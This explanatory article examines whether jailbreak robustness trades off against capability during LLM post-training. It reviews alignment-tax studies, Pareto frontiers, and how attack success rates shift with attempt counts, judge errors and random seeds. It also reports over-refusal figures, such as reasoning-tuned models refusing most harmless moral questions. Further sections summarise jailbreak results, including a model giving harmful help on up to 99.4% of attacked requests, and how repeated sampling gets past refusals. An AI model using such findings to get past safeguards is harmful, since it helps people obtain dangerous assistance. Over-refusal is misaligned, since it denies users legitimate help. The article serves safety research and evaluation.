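# Is jailbreak robustness traded off against capability gains during post-training?

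## What the claim says and what would count as a trade-off

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, writes working code and refuses to help with tasks such as making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak robustness is how well a model, or the whole product around it, keeps refusing when given such inputs.

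Many people suspect that making a model more capable during post-training makes it easier to jailbreak, and that making it safer makes it less capable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) found mixed evidence on whether trade-offs between safety and performance are fundamental in language models, and listed their causes as an open research question. The matter remains unsettled partly because people use the word "trade-off" for several different findings.

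### How post-training teaches a model to refuse

Verma's practitioner book *What Broke & Why* (2026) divides post-training by the source of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, the signal is a judgement about which of two answers is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute and trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running a unit test or comparing a number with the correct one.

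Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a standard way of producing reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as the output of a simple deterministic function, usually a yes or a no. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one model's output distribution differs from another's, to keep the model close to its starting point as training increases its reward.

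Real pipelines mix these ingredients. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained an open model with SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. In that last stage, programs scored some answers and other language models scored the rest.

Refusals can enter at any stage, but SFT is the easiest place to see how. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a common form of the training objective, which in simplified notation is:

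L = α · L(harmful prompts, refusals) + (1 − α) · L(harmless prompts, helpful answers)

Each L on the right is an error that training is meant to reduce, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. Raising α puts more weight on refusing and may make the model less useful, for example through over-refusal, where it also turns down harmless requests. The formula alone doesn't imply a trade-off, because a model that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one has a small error on both terms, whatever α is. Experiments are needed to show whether training can find such a model.

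Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how refusal changes during Olmo 3's training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate for the ordinary chat version was 3.0%. Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning partly reversed that increase, bringing it to 3.9%. So nearly all of the improvement came from SFT, and the later stages reversed a little of it.

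Those figures are harmful-response rates, meaning the share of plainly worded harmful requests, with no attack applied, that the model answers harmfully. Jailbreak robustness is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get the harmful output. Anwar and colleagues review evidence that safety fine-tuning changes a model rather superficially and leaves harmful knowledge in place that a well-chosen prompt can still draw out. A model can therefore refuse almost all plainly worded harmful requests and still produce harmful output under attack. An experiment that records only refusals of plain requests doesn't measure jailbreak robustness, even when its results are cited in arguments about jailbreaks.

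Trained refusals are also only one of the defences in a deployed product. Developers can add separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Together, these defences are called "safeguards", and they can stop a jailbreak even when the model's own refusals fail.

### Three claims inside one

The general suspicion contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

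One claim is that capability training erodes safety. To test this, a researcher takes a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, trains it on something useful such as mathematics, and compares its refusals before and after. If it refuses less reliably afterwards, this is called forgetting, which means a model loses behaviour it learned earlier when it is trained on something else.

Another claim runs in the opposite direction: safety training costs capability. This cost is the alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

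tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the score on some set of general tests, and the answer depends a lot on which tests the set includes. When Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, safety training by SFT and then DPO, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 67.3 to 43.3, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell only from 71.1 to 69.0. Either drop could be reported as the capability loss from safety training.

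The term "alignment tax" entered the research literature largely through *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether aligned models perform worse than raw ones and found little such loss in the larger models it tested. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anwar and colleagues avoid the term, partly because it suggests that accepting worse performance is enough to get an aligned model.

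The remaining claim is that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. This is a comparison between different models, usually finished products from different companies, and is the hardest of the three to interpret. Latif and colleagues point out that released models can differ in training data, scale, objectives and the settings in which they run. They also differ in how much their makers spent on safety, which outsiders can rarely see.

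One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that reinforcement learning on mathematics weakens refusals in every model, and that every large laboratory repairs the damage before release. Capability training would then erode safety, but the most capable products might still be the hardest to jailbreak.

### The Pareto frontier

A strict trade-off claim is about what is achievable, so it covers post-training recipes that nobody has tried as well as existing ones. The standard tool for analyzing such a claim is the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable results at which neither robustness nor capability can improve unless the other gets worse.

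Take an invented example in which a laboratory scores its models out of 100 on capability and on jailbreak robustness.

| Recipe | Capability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C (B with more safety data) | 70 | 80 |

A line through two models on a chart can look like a frontier even when neither model is on the real one. If B scores ten points higher than A on capability and twenty points lower on robustness, there seems to be a trade-off. But if someone then trains C, which is as capable as B and as robust as A, neither A nor B was on the frontier. In this example, B was less robust because it had too little safety data, so the gap between A and B was not a trade-off.

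C does not prove that there are no trade-offs anywhere. Perhaps no recipe can score 75 on capability while keeping 80 on robustness. C would then be on the true frontier, and the next gain in capability would reduce robustness. Finding one better recipe is enough to refute a supposed trade-off between two others, but failing to find one, however many times, does not establish that none exists.

For the same reason, a frontier that researchers draw from their own results is specific to the methods they used. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring problem, steering the values that a Qwen model expresses. It plots the change in the target value against the side effects on other values for six checkpoints from an SFT run and six from a DPO run. The two methods produced separate frontiers in different regions of the chart. Someone who had tried only one method could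 easily have mistaken its frontier for a limit on what is possible.

### Three reasons for a loss

When a model loses robustness as it gains capability, or loses capability as it gains robustness, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

**Objective conflict** is a trade-off that exists because no single output can satisfy both goals. If a stranger asks a locksmith to open a neighbour's front door, the locksmith can satisfy the stranger or protect the neighbour, and more skill with locks does not help. Askell and colleagues wrote that helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others will clearly conflict when someone asks for help with a harmful activity. Ambiguous requests create the same problem. If a nurse and a poisoner type the same question about a lethal dose, any fixed answer will either fail the nurse or endanger the poisoner's target.

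This kind of conflict arises in fewer cases than it may seem to. Solving an equation and refusing to help with a weapon are responses to different inputs, so it is logically possible for one model to do both well. The harder cases involve knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model proficient enough in biology research that it might also help someone create a biological weapon.

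**Training interference** is a loss caused by updates for one goal disturbing parameters that the other goal depends on. Similarly, a tennis player who spends the winter playing squash may lose their tennis backhand. The two strokes are compatible, and alternating between the sports might have preserved both.

In a neural network it is possible to write down what "disturb" means. Training moves the parameters by a small step Δθ. If g is the gradient of the model's error on general tasks, meaning the direction in which that error rises fastest, then Sun and colleagues approximate the effect of a safety update as:

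change in general error ≈ ⟨g, Δθ⟩

The brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much the two directions overlap. A positive value means the safety step makes the model worse at general tasks. A value of zero means that, to a first approximation, the step doesn't harm general performance, so another recipe can provide the safety without the decline. Sun and colleagues don't claim that this explains every alignment tax, and they also list data choice, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity as explanations.

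**Under-investment** is a loss of robustness that more or better safety data, compute or engineering would remove at the same capability. Recipe B was an example. It resembles a shop that doubles its floor space, keeps its one night guard and sees thefts go up, when a second guard would prevent the increase.

Correcting under-investment still takes real resources. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes developer time and extra compute in the tax, alongside lost performance, and the extra time can be noticeable even in small experiments. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, plain safety fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes. Mixing in general data to protect capability took 4 hours 5 minutes, and their own capability-preserving method took 2 hours 56 minutes.

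Suppose the money for recipe C's safety data could instead have bought recipe D, which scores 75 on capability and 60 on robustness. Because its budget is fixed, the laboratory has to choose between C and D, even though the technology would allow something better than either. Competition makes that choice harder. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about safety methods that are complicated to implement. Still, a developer can fix under-investment by spending more, but can't fix objective conflict that way.

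### Three tests

Telling these causes apart requires experiments that measure safety and capability together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reaches the same conclusion from research on the alignment tax, and adds that the results do not justify assuming that a loss of utility is unavoidable. Three kinds of experiment are especially informative.

One test is to vary the safety data while holding capability fixed. If the loss of robustness shrinks as safety data grows, under-investment in safety explains at least that part of the loss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes close to this design. It compared two copies of a model, one whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text and one whose pretraining ended with safety text. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The copy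 that had seen safety text lost far less of its tendency to refuse, so the arithmetic training alone did not determine how much was lost. However, the experiment measured refusal rather than resistance to attack, and it added the safety data before post-training began. A clean test must also confirm that both copies improved equally at the puzzle, since a model that learns less may also forget less.

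**One test is to change the training method and see whether the frontier moves.** If a new method gives more of one goal with no less of the other, the old method caused the loss, and interference is the likely explanation. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the safety tax to SFT itself, which disturbs general reasoning by spreading its updates over every word of a response. Concentrating the updates on the few words that determine whether a response is safe improved robustness to unfamiliar jailbreaks as well as the balance between safety and reasoning.

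Sun and colleagues instead removed from each safety update the part that overlaps with general-capability gradients. Their results show why both capability and safety scores need to be checked. On Qwen2.5 7B, trained with SFT and then DPO, both improved compared with the standard method. Instruction following rose from 51.9 to 64.0, and the score on StrongReject, a safety test, rose from 95.5 to 97.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following rose from 43.3 to 57.7, but StrongReject fell from 99.9 to 94.5 and another safety score fell from 59.4 to 45.8. The Llama result looks more like a move along the frontier than a shift of the frontier itself, although the average that Sun and colleagues report rose for both models.

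**Another test is to train on both goals together instead of in sequence.** If capability training wears away refusals only because it comes last, mixing the two should prevent the damage. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) compares every order on four open models, using simulated tasks in which a model operates software tools and can cause harm through carelessness. This kind of safety differs from jailbreak resistance, but the same design applies to both. When safety training came first, 84% of its gains survived later helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gains. Training on both at once gave results along the same trade-off line between safety and helpfulness, and no model was both safe and helpful.

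That does not prove that the two objectives conflict, because models can be both safe and helpful on these tasks. On Plaut's scale from 0 to 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while the four open models started out below 1.8 for safety. The training data also included examples of safe and helpful behaviour. Plaut leaves open whether DPO is too limited to produce such behaviour, whether the combined dataset was too small (it held far fewer usable pairs than the others), or whether the two goals interact in some deeper way.

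## How robustness is measured and how the numbers mislead

Researchers usually measure safety in these tests in the same way. They take a list of harmful requests, such as the 440 in SORRY-Bench, and send each one to the model, either unchanged or with a jailbreak applied. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer harmful or harmless. The score is the share of requests whose answers are labeled harmful.

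Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this procedure into symbols. In slightly simplified form, for a request P, an attack τ, a model L and a judge J that outputs 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

score = average over all requests of J(L(τ(P)); P)

If τ changes nothing, the score is the harmful-response rate. Confusingly, jailbreak papers often call this the "baseline attack success rate". Changing the requests, attack or judge can change the score a lot, even if the model stays the same.

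### Plain requests and attacks

Many studies cited in the trade-off debate don't include jailbreak attacks. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench but left out the reworded versions of each request that test the effect of writing style and persuasion.

Benchmarks labelled "adversarial" don't always test jailbreaks. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety, based on tests with five "adversarial safety benchmarks". Those benchmarks are lists of unsafe instructions on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. Cho and colleagues gave them to the models in a deliberately minimal template, with no jailbreak applied. Their result may well be right, but it only covers how models refuse plain requests.

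A model's compliance with harmful requests can be far higher under jailbreak attacks than when it is asked directly. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just introduced the model, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, meaning that outsiders can download its parameters. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under jailbreak attacks, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

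A change in one rate doesn't imply a change in the other, either. Suppose further training doubled Kimi's harmful-response rate to 0.6%. Kimi already had almost no robustness to that particular attack, so it could lose very little more, even though the higher rate would look like a loss of safety.

Some studies do use adversarial prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as one minus the attack success rate on HADES, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The score fell from 80% for ordinary chat models to 20% for distilled reasoning models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. This is evidence about jailbreak robustness, although a fixed list of prompts is a weaker test than an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

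A low score can be misleading too. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect result on any safety benchmark but be useless. In part of Kini and colleagues' study, models that had learned to reason through SFT refused 82.7% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, while the chat versions refused 0.5%.

### How many tries the attacker gets

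An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow for each request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang's attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

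Repeating a plain request can be nearly as effective as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random. For 83% of the requests, a judge flagged at least one answer as harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier used the same requests and a similar judge, and reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

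In an experiment on Llama 2, the attack success rate on one try stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate over 49 tries rose as the answers became more varied. Post-training that changes how varied a model's answers are could therefore change the many-try rate, even if the average answer is no more harmful than before.

Some of the 160 requests aren't harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. Training that reduces a model's over-refusal will make it look less safe on a list like this.

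### Errors by the judge

Suppose that a share α of a model's answers is truly harmful. The judge catches a share h of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is then:

score = h · α + f · (1 − α)

In their worked example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. It follows from these figures that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, although the two are equally safe.

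The same thing can happen when one model is compared before and after post-training, because post-training changes how a model writes, and some habits of style can confuse a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models. The answers came from four jailbreak methods and from repeated direct requests. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Taking a vote among them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false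 alarms.

However, people labelled only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that are easy to classify. The judges being tested would score better on the full mix of answers in an ordinary test. The study also doesn't estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed. It is strong evidence that false alarms inflate attack success rates, but much weaker evidence about how often judges miss harmful answers.

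Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress between studies can depend substantially on which judge the researchers picked.

### When a broken answer counts as a harmful one

Responses are especially hard for judges to score when training has damaged a model's ability to write. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets. The models were Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion. Four datasets had answers that a program could check: school mathematics (GSM8k), science problems with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). The fifth, Alpaca,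 covered general instruction following.

The study used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones. It tried four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset, for a total of 80 training runs, each lasting five epochs, or passes through the data. To measure safety, it used 1,840 plainly worded harmful requests from existing benchmarks. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

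The harmful-response rate generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and Qwen 4B was safer. Only Llama 1B was worse on average. Accuracy on the trained task mostly kept rising, so a researcher who stopped after one epoch could have reported a trade-off that further training would have largely removed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered.

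The averages hide some large exceptions. This table compares several of the original models with their most accurate fine-tuned versions.

| Model and training task | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 57.7 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
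| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice science | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

The multiple-choice rows, which show a few points of accuracy gained and 20 or 30 points of safety lost, seem to overstate the trade-off. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained on multiple-choice questions had started to answer other questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. When a model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too.

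A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. The model has lost the ability to write a normal answer, which is a capability, but the judge mistakenly records this as a loss of safety. The model then appears to have gained capability and lost safety, when at least part of what it lost was another capability.

This doesn't show that the model is still safe, since it hasn't refused anything. To find out, researchers would need safety questions in the format the model can still handle, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest writing some.

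The choice of judge and benchmark affected the results even when the answers were readable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with Llama Guard and with a second judge that measured only compliance. For Llama 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose. After mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

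The same study also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the fine-tuning updates to preserve the changes made by safety training. For Llama 1B on science problems, the safest SafeLoRA version lowered the harmful-response rate from ordinary LoRA's 10.8% to 6.0%, but also lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 46.3%, which is the expected trade-off. The most accurate SafeLoRA version did better than ordinary LoRA on both measures for Qwen 4B on mathematics, but worse on both for Qwen 8B on science problems. Someone who tested only one model could have found any of these three patterns.

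### The same recipe with different scores

Even when the model, data and judge are all fixed, the result varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, repeating each run five times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. After four epochs on one dataset, Llama 1B complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 harmful answers on a test of 440 requests.

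Testing the same model again also gave different results. One model was prompted twice to insult a group of foreign students. Its first response scolded the user, and its second was racist abuse. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful-response rate for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with one training run might have found a decrease.

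More epochs either raised the harmful-response rate or left it high, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw most of their models recover. The two studies used different training settings and mostly different models, so it's hard to say which pattern is more typical. Fine-tuning raised the rate substantially for both open models on both datasets with every seed, so noise alone doesn't explain that increase. But a lucky run could produce smaller differences, such as those between two fine-tuned models or two repair methods.

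Results for larger changes in training can also depend on the benchmark. Latif and colleagues tested a version of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics. It gave unsafe answers to 35.1% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, about four percentage points lower than the pretrained model's rate. On AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, its rate was 39.2%, about four points higher than the pretrained model's.

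Few researchers report how uncertain their scores are. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review in which Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### A checklist for reading trade-off results

- Which attack did the researchers use, and how many tries did it get at each request? If they sent each plain request once, they measured refusal.
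- Which judge did they use, and did people check its labels separately for each model? A single accuracy figure can hide different errors before and after training.
- Did they test for over-refusal? XSTest, for example, includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- Were the answers coherent? Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, alongside safety scores.
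- How much did the score vary across seeds? A difference between two models means little if it is no larger than the gap between two runs of the same recipe.

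## What theory predicts

Unlike an experiment, a theorem could rule out recipes that nobody has tried, provided that its assumptions match real training.

### A precedent in image classifiers

Researchers argued about a similar tradeoff in image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training picture that most misleads the classifier, then trains the classifier on the altered picture. This makes classifiers much harder to fool, but often less accurate on unaltered pictures.

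Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness may unavoidably reduce accuracy, and proved that it does for an invented task. In this task, a classifier must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, which is too little to flip the first feature but enough to reverse all the weak ones at once.

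If the reliable feature is right with probability p, and the classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both. The limit comes from the task, so more data doesn't raise it.

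*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that under its definition this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. For some inputs, the reliable feature happens to be wrong. After the attacker reverses the hints, every feature of such an input points to the wrong label, and even someone who knew exactly how the data arose would choose that label, so the attack has in effect changed the right answer.

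Adversarial changes to real images are supposed to be invisible to people. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people therefore classify such images both accurately and robustly, so the two goals must be compatible. They attributed the accuracy lost in robust training to a shortage of data.

A simple example is a linear model with three unknown coefficients whose true values are 1, 0 and 5. The training data determines only the third. Training picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data, so it estimates 0, 0 and 5. If we add a correct data point from which it follows that the first two coefficients sum to 1, the estimates become 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The estimate of the first coefficient is now closer to the truth, but the estimate of the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. If the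 second input varies much more than the first, the model's overall error goes up, even though the new data point is correct and a perfect model exists. With enough data, the model would learn every coefficient correctly.

Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training to supply more data. An ordinary classifier labels many unlabelled pictures, and a second classifier then trains adversarially on these and the original pictures. They proved that this eliminates the trade-off in the linear case, given unlimited unlabelled data. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, adding 500,000 unlabelled ones.

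| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Standard, with extra pictures | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra pictures, and by 4.6 points with them, compared with a standard classifier that had the same pictures. The extra pictures raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, but they did not eliminate the loss. The loss also depends on the attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and slightly raised ordinary accuracy.

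Raghunathan and colleagues cite a result by Min and colleagues that helps reconcile the two sides. The trade-off remains even with infinite data if an attacker can make changes large enough to alter the right answer, but it disappears with enough data if the changes are smaller. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real pictures fit the second case, because pictures from different categories are rarely close enough for a small change to turn one into the other.

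If a jailbreak hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a role-play or a cipher, the model should still refuse, and a model that understands the request could do so without refusing anything harmless. Refusing harmful requests still conflicts with answering harmless ones when, for example, a nurse and a poisoner type the same question.

The numbers don't apply to jailbreaks, though. The theorems allow the attacker only small changes, but a jailbreak can be any text. They also concern accuracy on the task under attack. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the classifier debate is more relevant to over-refusal than to skill at mathematics or coding.

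### Fine-tuning under a safety constraint

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two strategies for keeping an aligned model safe while fine-tuning it on a new task.

One strategy is to include safety data in the fine-tuning. The original safety data is often unavailable, so the developer uses a substitute, or "proxy", and minimises:

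task loss + λ · loss on the proxy safety data

The loss is lower when the model gives the target answers a higher probability, and λ sets the weight given to safety. Chen and colleagues define the safety gap as the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss. The capability gap is the same difference for the task data. They assume that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can produce the target answers, and that training finds the best solution.

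They prove an upper bound on the safety gap. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and the others grow as the proxy data's prompts and answers differ more from the original data's. Raising λ therefore can't make the bound small if the proxy data is a poor match.

The bound on the capability gap is more revealing:

capability gap ≤ λ · Σ (share of x in the safety data) · KL(safety answers to x, task answers to x)

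The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, which Chen and colleagues call context overlap. Suppose 1% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the responses to those prompts are refusals 90% of the time in the safety data and 10% of the time in the task data. The KL divergence on those prompts is then about 1.76, so with λ = 1 the capability gap is at most 0.018. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum and the capability gap are both zero, however large λ is.

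If the task and safety prompts did not overlap, the developer could put as much weight on safety as they liked without losing any capability, which is close to the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But this result depends heavily on the assumption about what the model can learn. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task answers to task prompts and the safety answers to all other prompts. If training can always reach such a model, there is no interference, and the only conflict is over the shared prompts.

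Even that conflict may be avoidable. As λ rises, the upper bound on the safety gap falls and the one on the capability gap rises, but the actual gaps could be far below these bounds. To prove a fundamental trade-off, Chen and colleagues would need a lower bound, meaning a loss that no model could avoid.

In the other strategy, the developer uses no safety data but keeps the model's parameters within a distance ε of their original values. If the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance in that region, the safety gap can grow by at most L · ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, it grows by at most 0.2. The "loss landscape" matters because the model can move a long way without much harm where the safety loss is flat, but even a small move could be dangerous where it is steep.

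Chen and colleagues also prove a minimum improvement on the task, which is larger when the task loss slopes steeply and curves gently. The proof relies on a step of a particular length, so it holds only if ε is large enough to allow that step. A very small ε protects safety but may keep the model from learning much.

Their experiments on Llama 2 7B fit these predictions. Proxy data preserved the original behaviour better when its answers came from the same model as the original answers. Fine-tuning on code, which had little in common with the alignment data, produced the smallest capability gap. Limiting how far the parameters moved kept the alignment gap small but left a larger capability gap.

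However, the "safety" data in these experiments was Orca, a general instruction dataset covering tasks such as summarising and reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured how well a model keeps one set of answers while learning another, but they didn't measure refusals or jailbreaks.

### A formula for safety drift in reinforcement learning

Cho and colleagues prove a theorem about RLVR with a KL penalty. They group a model's possible answers to a prompt into "paths". Each path r has a success rate g(r), which is its average reward, and a safety rate s(r). They assume that training changes only how often the model takes each path, not the path's success or safety rate.

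Suppose the original model takes path r with probability p(r) and the trained model takes it with probability q(r). For a single prompt, training tries to maximise:

Σ q(r) · g(r) − β · KL(q, p)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is:

q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity being maximised equals β · log Z − β · KL(q, q\*). The first term is fixed, and KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the best solution.

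In other words, training multiplies the probability of each path by a weight, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and then rescales. The model's new safe share is the original average of s · w divided by the original average of w. Subtracting the old safe share, which is the average of s, gives:

change in safe share = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the safe paths tend to earn more reward and negative if the unsafe ones do. E[w] is the average weight. The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof by Cho and colleagues establishes this exact formula.

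Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible responses. The original model refuses 80% of the time, which is safe and earns a reward of 0, and complies 20% of the time, which is unsafe and earns a reward of 1. Let β = 1.

| Path | Original share | Reward | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Comply | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

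The average weight is 0.80 + 0.54 = 1.34, so the new share of refusals is 0.80 / 1.34, or about 0.60. The formula gives the same answer, since the covariance is about −0.275 and dividing it by 1.34 gives a drop of 0.20.

If both paths earn the same reward, they have the same weight, so rescaling restores the original shares and safety doesn't change. If refusing earned 1 and complying earned 0, refusals would rise to about 92%. In this theory, the effect of reinforcement learning on safety therefore depends on which answers the reward favours.

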